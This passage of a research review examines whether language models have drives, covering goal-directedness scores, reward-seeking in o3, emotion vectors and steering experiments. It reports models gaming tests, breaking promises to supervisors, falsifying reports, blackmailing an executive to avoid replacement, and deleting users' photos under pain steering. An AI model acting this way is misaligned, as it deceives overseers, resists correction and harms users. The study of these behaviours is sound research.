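But Qwen's behaviour when resources are plentiful doesn't look like a response to a need, since a hungry animal stops eating once it is full. Using the grid 19.7 times supplies 197 units of power, and four agents can use only 52 units in 13 turns.

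Mohammadi and Yavari also gave two of the worst offenders simulated hormones. "Cortisol" rose when an agent used the grid, and "endorphin" rose when it shared power or joined the others at a discussion table. The agents received these levels only as text. When cortisol was high enough, the simulation added a sentence about feeling guilty and having "an impulse to rectify my mistake".

For comparison, some agents had no hormones but had the same moral and emotional instructions in their prompt from the start. The table shows the average number of times the four agents used the grid per run.

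| Model and conditions | Instructions only | Hormones | Hormones and a memory of past offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, scarce power | 20.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, scarce power | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, ample power | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, ample power | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

Without the memory, the hormones had a clear advantage over plain instructions only for Qwen, and only when power was scarce. Mohammadi and Yavari found that agents with only the instructions sometimes planned to break the rule and make up for it later. Agents had less opportunity to plan this way when a message arrived after they broke the rule.

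This design can't rule out role-play, because a model told that it feels guilty may apologise just to follow the script. A stronger test would change an agent's power halfway through a run without telling it how to feel. If a sudden surplus stopped it from using the grid, and a later shortage made it start again, low power would at least be acting as a drive within the simulation.

### Measuring effort apart from ability

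A model that fails to reach a goal may lack the ability, or it may not be using the ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) separates these explanations by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is unreliable, so it needs to take several and average them. The researchers calculate its goal-directedness as follows:

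1. They ask the model only to estimate the height of a block, and record how far off it is.
2. They simulate the towers it would build if it chose blocks with errors of that size.
3. They give it the whole task and see how tall its towers really are.

The score is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Suppose a tower of two random blocks is 15 centimetres tall on average, and the model can measure well enough to reach 17. If its towers average 16, its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it does as well as its ability allows.

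All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed. The models ranked in a similar order across different tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about each model. Everitt and colleagues tested them in March and April 2025, so the scores are out of date.

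The method measures only how hard a model pursues the goal in its prompt. A model trained to finish quickly may stop measuring early because speed competes with accuracy, much as an animal saves energy while it looks for food. A low score could therefore mean that the model has another goal. Role-play also remains possible when the score is high, because a model that perfectly played a diligent assistant would score 1.

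### Siding with the grader

Training may also give a model goals that no prompt mentions. In RL, a grader scores the model's answers, often automatically. The model could learn to do what its developers want, or to work out what the grader will reward. The two produce the same behaviour in training as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, just as going for the coin and going to the end of the level did in CoinRun.

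Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second tendency reward-seeking. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describes a user asking a late version for a random odd number. The text also contained a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

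Such examples are suggestive, but a model may treat a note in its prompt as a trick. To avoid this, the researchers changed what the model believed before giving it a task:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a world in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. For example, the grader might want single quotation marks and users double ones.
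2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared their styles.

If the first copy used single quotes in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The researchers had to make the grader's preferences conflict with someone else's because a model that learns only the grader's preferences may infer that users share them.

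Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during training, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The gaps changed much less when the documents instead set users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law against one another.

The researchers then used documents about honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and 24% of the time if it had learned the reverse. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

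This experiment resembles outcome devaluation. The researchers changed which behaviour would earn the grader's approval, and the model adjusted without first being rewarded or punished for responding to the change. A fixed habit of breaking promises would have appeared equally in both copies.

It also answers the role-play objection better than the other designs. The prompt didn't tell the model whose preference to follow, and the documents described what people and graders wanted but didn't describe AI systems going along with it, so the model had no behaviour to copy. All the versions had learned from the same text before RL, so a character borrowed from that text can't by itself explain why later versions sided more with the grader. Rl may have strengthened a role, such as a student who writes whatever the examiner wants. But a role that holds across many tasks and changes with beliefs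 about the outcome is hard to distinguish from a goal.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. It mostly identified the right target, but in three of four tests the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training rather than to the method. In another check, a model that outside researchers had trained to cheat on tests had an average gap of 86 points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 before that training.

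The trend also may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for this result to show which part of o3's training caused the effect.

### Why reward-seeking may spread

A way of thinking that tends to earn high reward will become more common during RL. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a simple mathematical model, argues from this that varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose training includes 100 kinds of task in equal numbers. A trick that works for only one kind is reinforced in at most 1% of training, whereas thinking about what the grader will reward can be reinforced in all of it. In the essay's model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very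 rare at first, as long as the tasks are varied enough.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The paper argues that developers need to identify these pressures to address the root cause of unwanted traits.

Varied training corrected the agent's goal in CoinRun, but it may not correct reward-seeking, because adding tasks doesn't create cases where seeking reward differs from doing what the grader rewards. A model that correctly predicts the grader's judgement never loses reward by following it, even when the grader is wrong, so RL can't directly penalise reward-seeking.

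The explanation involves no drive. If it is right, RL can spread a goal simply because pursuing it was rewarded in training, which is further evidence against the causal claim that goals arise only from drives.

### Whether seeking reward is a need

A model that seeks reward might seem to have a drive like hunger. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the standard reward-seeker as an AI that wants high reward in the current episode, meaning its present attempt at a task. The table applies the four-part drive test to this case and to the experiments that described needs or costs in words.

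| Feature | Points games | *BioBlue* | Survival simulation | Seeking reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A variable that changes over time | No, the prompt fixes the intensity | Simulated levels | Simulated power | The score can change, but it doesn't run down |
| A preferred range | No | Within 10 units of the target | Enough power to survive | No known range, since more is better |
| An error signal that alters priorities | No | Deviation from the target, which the models sometimes ignored | Low power, at least for some models | Beliefs about the grader alter priorities, but no known shortage does |
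| Actions that restore the variable | No | Adding units or waiting | Getting power | There is no deficit to restore |

In the two simulations, a model and its simulated body could together have a drive, but the model has no regulated variable of its own. On the present evidence, reward-seeking is a learned goal rather than a need. The late version of o3 clearly changed its priorities to suit the grader, but nothing suggests that it did so because it was short of reward.

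It is harder to say whether this goal is ever satiated. If a grader only passes or fails each answer, a model gains nothing by continuing after it passes, but it can start again on the next task. Stopping may not mean the goal is satiated, just as a worker paid by the job stops when each job is done but still wants more money.

Researchers could test for satiation by giving one copy of a model a long run of high scores and another a long run of low ones, then telling both that the next answer counts as much as the earlier ones. If reward satiated models as food satiates animals, the copy given high scores should tailor its next answer less to the grader's preferences. If both copies tailored their answers equally, developers couldn't expect to make a reward-seeking model safer by giving it plenty of reward.

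A model might also seek approval as a means to something else, such as stopping its developers from changing another goal. It might then stop seeking approval once it no longer needed it. For as long as the grader had power over it, though, it could behave identically to a model that sought approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both kinds of model.

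## What measurements inside language models show

Researchers often can't tell from a language model's behaviour whether it is pursuing something for its own sake, but they can also examine what the model computes. A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to concepts, and researchers represent each such pattern as a vector. They can measure how active a vector is. They can also add it to the activations, which is called steering, to see how the model's output changes.

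### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for vectors for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They extracted them as follows:

1. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each word, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences that emotion.
2. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories, starting at the 50th token, when the emotion should be apparent.
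3. They subtracted the average for all the emotions, which left what was distinctive about each one.
4. They removed patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral text.

The vectors respond to what a message means as well as to emotional words. When a user reports taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the dose rises to dangerous levels, even though the rest of the message stays the same.

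To test whether the vectors predict preferences, the researchers listed 64 activities and asked the model to choose between the two in every pair, in both orders. They converted the choices into scores like chess ratings. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The model tended to prefer activities that activated the "blissful" vector (*r* = 0.71) and to reject those that activated the "hostile" vector (*r* = −0.74).

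The researchers then steered the model while it read the descriptions of half the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual chess rating scale, if the model had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, those that better predicted the model's preferences also tended to change them more (*r* = 0.85).

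So the vectors affect the model's choices and aren't just correlated with them. But the model only stated a preference and never had to carry out the activity. The steering also acted on the words describing each activity, so it may have made the activity seem more attractive without changing anything like the model's own mood.

### Desperation and cheating

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes coding tasks that the model couldn't complete honestly. The "desperate" vector was weak during the first attempt, rose after each failure, and peaked when the model considered a trick that would pass the tests without solving the problem. It fell once the trick had worked. Steering with "desperate" increased cheating, and steering with "calm" reduced it. In some of the extra cases of cheating, the model's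 reasoning was methodical and showed no sign of desperation.

The researchers found similar effects in a fictional scenario where the model, working as an email assistant, learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. "Desperate" raised that rate and "calm" lowered it. Moderate "anger" also increased blackmail, but strong "anger" led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

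The coding example looks a lot like a drive, because a signal rises while something is wrong and falls when an action corrects it. However, the "desperate" vector also became active when the model read the executive's own desperate emails. That makes it a poor guide to the model's own state, as a hunger signal would be if it also rose when a rat saw another hungry rat. Steering also changes the vector's activity artificially, so these experiments show what the vector can do but not how much of the model's ordinary cheating it causes.

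### Later replications

Other researchers have found similar vectors in smaller models with public weights. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, reproduced the correlation between emotion vectors and preferences in Llama 3.1 8B. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found that the main axis of variation among emotion vectors in two other models correlated with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The best correlations were 0.76 and 0.83, compared with 0.81 for Claude. The correlation with ratings of intensity was weaker and depended on which model had written the stories.

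They didn't test steering, and the correlations are less impressive than they look. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that a much simpler analysis of the emotion words would reveal a similar structure, because the structure reflects how people write about emotions. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) adds some causal evidence. In that study, three raters who didn't know which outputs came from which condition agreed that steering towards joy or anger changed the tone as intended. Steering towards anger also made the text incoherent, so a change in behaviour under steering can partly reflect damage.

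### Emotions that follow the text

Emotion vectors track the emotion that matters most to the current or upcoming text, whoever has it, whereas a hungry rat's energy reserves stay low whatever it is looking at. At the end of a user's message, the vectors mostly reflect the user's situation, and just before the reply they reflect the tone of the reply. When Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions, and may return to Claude's own reactions when the story ends.

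Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotional state that the model holds in persistent activity. But earlier parts of a conversation can still affect the model through attention, a mechanism that retrieves information from earlier tokens. In one test, a user said that their marriage had been going either well or badly, then described plans for an anniversary party in identical words. Activity in the model's later layers still differed between the two versions while it read about the party, and the "happy" vector was much stronger before the reply when the marriage was going well. Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion is not External Knowledge*, located some of the components that pick out earlier emotional cues, which can remain relevant after a conversation changes topic.

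The model also keeps a cache of intermediate results for the tokens it has read, so it doesn't have to recompute them. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) tested whether this cache can carry a good or bad state that the text doesn't reveal. The researchers had a model write several short passages about two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. The model then reread the passages, and the researchers steered it towards positive or negative emotion only while it read the ones about one zone. They then switched the steering off and asked which zone it would like to continue in. In five of seven models, positive steering made the model favour that zone and negative steering made it favour the other, although the text was the same every time.

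The steering apparently made a zone seem good or bad for anyone, so the effect doesn't seem to be a memory of how the model itself was doing. When the passages described visits by a person called Maya, steering changed the model's own choice about as much. It also changed the model's prediction of what a third person, who had visited neither zone, would choose.

Entries in this cache don't change once they are written, unlike the reading on a fuel gauge, which falls as fuel is used. When nobody is steering the model, the cache also depends entirely on the text and the model's fixed weights, so software could delete it and rebuild it by running the same text through the model again. By contrast, nobody could work out a rat's fat reserves from a record of what the rat had seen. If a language model in ordinary use has a variable that runs low, that variable must therefore be recorded in its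 text or kept somewhere outside the model.

### Whether models correct an imposed state

Berg and Kaiser also gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, tools that could apply or remove steering. The model's only information about what the steering did was its own output. Under the strongest negative steering, it used the removal tool on about 35% of turns, and at half that strength on about 21%. It removed positive steering on only 4 to 5% of turns and steering in random directions on about 7%. When it could apply positive steering to itself, it did so in 13.5% of conversations, not significantly more than the 10% when it had not been steered before.

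An animal regulating its temperature behaves similarly, acting when it is too cold and otherwise not. But the model left the negative steering on in most turns, and it may have been reacting to the gloomy text it had just written. The researchers also caused the disturbance, whereas a rat gets hungry on its own.

Results from other models don't form a clear pattern. Researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute gave two Qwen models 40 vectors that the models could apply to themselves. Neither model used them during ordinary tasks. When a simulated user kept rejecting its work, the smaller model used them in up to 68% of runs, sometimes choosing vectors called "dumbed_down" and "ego_death". When it was free to experiment, it chose negative vectors about three times as often when the vectors worked as when they were placebos. A system trying to restore a good state would have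 little reason to do that.

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found a vector specific to pain in each of 25 models. Unlike the vectors for fear and negative emotion, it was more active when a user mistreated the model than when the user was suffering, so it is a better candidate for a signal about the model's own situation. The researchers then steered Qwen 2.5 models with this vector, after training them not to deny having such states. The steered models pressed buttons that deleted a user's photos or the model's own weights in 51 to 94% of trials, compared with 0 to 5% without steering. They did this even when the button offered nothing in return, so they weren't simply seeking relief. Given a choice between a harmful deletion and a harmless one, one model chose the harmful deletion 94% of the time. The researchers conclude that the vector mostly disrupts the models' avoidance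 of harm.

Asking models about such states doesn't help much. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) covers three small models in 36 combinations of model, question and steering strength. It reports that in 35 of these combinations, the model never identified an injected pain state as pain.

### A decoded map, goal and plan

A model's goals might be easier to find than its needs, because a goal in a simple task has a definite location. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through square grids towards a goal, one step at a time. The prompt contained the whole grid as text. The researchers then trained small networks, called probes, to predict what was in each cell from the model's activations.

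The best probe identified about 70% of the cells correctly. It was imprecise about walls, but its top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps off. The model seemed to act on this rough map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the decoded map. Some of these matches would happen by chance, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good.

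Another probe predicted the model's moves from its activations. It identified the next move 41.5% of the time before the model had written out its reasoning and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. From the activations before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. This suggests that the model represents part of a plan in advance, but a probe that had only learned that agents tend to keep going in the same direction would also beat random guessing.

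Decoding shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The goal's location was in the prompt, so finding some trace of it in the activations is unsurprising. To show that a representation guides behaviour, researchers have to change it and see whether the agent heads somewhere else.

Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the goal or the agent was in a different place. Changing a single layer at the tokens where they had read the map had no effect. The model's moves changed only when they replaced every layer, either at the tokens that described the grid or just before the model gave its answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about a grid is much like showing it a different grid, so the result doesn't identify a stored goal. The model might spread the goal over many tokens and layers, or look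 it up in the prompt at each step. In earlier work, researchers did find a representation of the board that affected which moves a model predicted in the board game Othello, so the method can succeed.

The agent did equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected the grid, which suggests that it was heading for the goal and not repeating familiar moves. But it picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, and when two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from its training text that keys lead to progress in games. If so, an association from human writing competed with the goal in the prompt, and neither depended on a need.

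### Candidates for an internal drive

A language model contains many quantities that change, and some stay within limits. The table compares the most plausible candidates with the four features of a drive.

| Candidate | Changes over time | Preferred range | Error alters priorities | Actions restore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion vectors | Yes, with the text | None known | Steering alters choices, but no lasting shortage is known to | Success can lower "desperate", but so can a change of subject |
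| Imposed negative steering, with a tool to remove it | Only when researchers apply it | Perhaps, in one model | Yes, on some turns | Yes, with the tool |
| Size of the activations | Yes | Yes, set by a formula | No | No, the formula does it |
| Neurons that adjust confidence | Yes | None known | They change how firm a prediction is, but signal no shortage | No |
| Distance from the model's usual character | Yes | Possibly the trained default | Not known | Not known |
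| Remaining context or budget | Yes, it shrinks with use | Enough to finish the task | Possibly | Sometimes |
| Training loss | Only during training | No, lower is better | It changes the weights, not present priorities | No, the training program lowers it |

The size of a model's activations is the clearest example of something that stays constant without a drive. Many models rescale their activations at each layer, which is called normalization. A common method divides each number by the square root of the average square, so 3 and 4 become about 0.85 and 1.13, and so do 30 and 40. The model does the same calculation whether or not the numbers were too large, and it never has to give up anything else to do it. Normalization doesn't respond to an error, whereas even the reflex that speeds up breathing does.

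Some neurons mainly change how confident a model is in its prediction of the next token, with little effect on which token it ranks first. They could prevent serious mistakes by keeping confidence at a sensible level. A drive, however, would have to make some actions more urgent than others, for example by leading the model to check a source when its confidence fell too low.

A model's distance from its usual character is a candidate for a drive because that character provides a reference point. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a pattern that measures how far a model has moved from the assistant it was trained to be, and reports that steering along this pattern changes how readily the model takes on other roles. For this to be a drive, moving away from the default would also have to make the model do something to return, such as bringing a conversation back to its task.

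The best candidate for a homeostatic variable in ordinary use is the model's remaining token budget. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and developers may also limit how many tokens it can use on a task. In a long coding session described by Anthropic, the "desperate" vector became active when Claude detected that it was using up its tokens. Since steering with the same vector increases cheating, a low budget might change the model's priorities much as hunger changes a rat's. But nobody has shown the whole chain, in which a low budget activates the vector more strongly and this changes the model's behaviour. Researchers could test it by giving copies of a model the same task with different budgets, checking which ones take shortcuts, and then suppressing the vector to see whether the difference disappears.

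Even then, the model might not be able to restore its budget. It can make room by replacing a long conversation with a summary, if the software allows this, but it can't get back tokens it has used. A budget that only shrinks is more like a deadline than like stored energy, because the model could hurry in response to it but couldn't replenish it.

### Regulation during training and in use

The training program calculates the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, after the model has produced its output, and then adjusts the weights. This is a reason to doubt that the model is trying to keep the loss low. Butlin makes the same point about reward in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*. In the usual kind of training, the reward for an answer arrives after the model has processed the question, so it can affect only how the changed model processes later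 questions.

Some programs do use evaluations while they run. If a model receives its past rewards as part of its input, it can use them to choose its next action without any change to its weights. Butlin also points out that a game-playing program can evaluate possible future positions after training. Neither example requires a variable that has to stay within a range.

Training may also leave a model with an internal estimate of how well it is doing. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes models that learned to move through a maze designed to have no emotional associations. The researchers extracted one vector from rewarded paths and another from punished ones. They report that the punishment vector aligned with negative emotions and made models describe themselves more negatively, even in tasks unrelated to the maze. The representation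 existed before the maze training, which put it to use. Berg and Kaiser similarly found that OLMo-2-32B had a representation of good and bad early on, but it had little influence on which zone the model chose until developers later trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

An estimate like this could work as an error signal while the model runs. But it measures success relative to goals, so the system must have a goal before it can detect that it is doing badly. In homeostatic theories, a shortage comes first and makes food worth pursuing. If the estimate guides these models, it is evidence that a system can have a purely functional sense of good and bad that comes from learning rather than from bodily needs.

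### Drives in the surrounding software

Developers usually run agents inside software that stores notes, counts spending and calls the model repeatedly. A variable in that software can last much longer than an emotion vector. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) describes an agent whose emotional state is a number that the software stores and updates after each turn. The paper reports that this state recovered after a hostile exchange, while a version of the agent that calculated its emotion afresh every turn showed no such recovery.

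A simple rule of this kind might keep 80% of the old value and add 20% of a new reading. If a hostile exchange pushes the value to −1 and the next readings are all 0, it goes to −0.8, then −0.64, then −0.51. This rule alone gives the agent a lasting state but not a drive, because the value returns toward 0 without the agent doing anything.

A homeostatic drive would be easy to add. Suppose an agent runs a website for months on a server whose disk slowly fills with records of its work. The software measures the free space and, when less than 10% is left, prompts the agent to make room before doing anything else. The agent deletes old files and goes back to running the website. This system has all four features, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that recharges itself.

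The drive belongs to the whole agent. The free space is on the disk and the language model responds to a signal about it, just as a rat's fat is stored outside its brain and its brain responds to a signal about how much there is. If the developers replaced the model, the agent would still have to keep its disk from filling up, but the original model would have no such need in an ordinary chat.

How much the model contributes to the agent's priorities depends on the design. If the software orders a clean-up at a fixed threshold, the software sets the priorities and the model only carries out the work. If the software only reports the free space, the model has to decide whether cleaning up matters more than fixing a broken page. It may get this wrong, as small models did when they had to keep two numbers near their targets. A developer can test whether the reading controls the agent's priorities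 by reporting that a nearly empty disk is almost full and checking whether the agent starts deleting files.

Drives of this kind are easier to inspect than anything in the activations, because the software defines the variable, its limits and its effects in plain code. But someone who tested only the language model would miss them, even if the finished agent protected its disk space, its funds or its access to a server.
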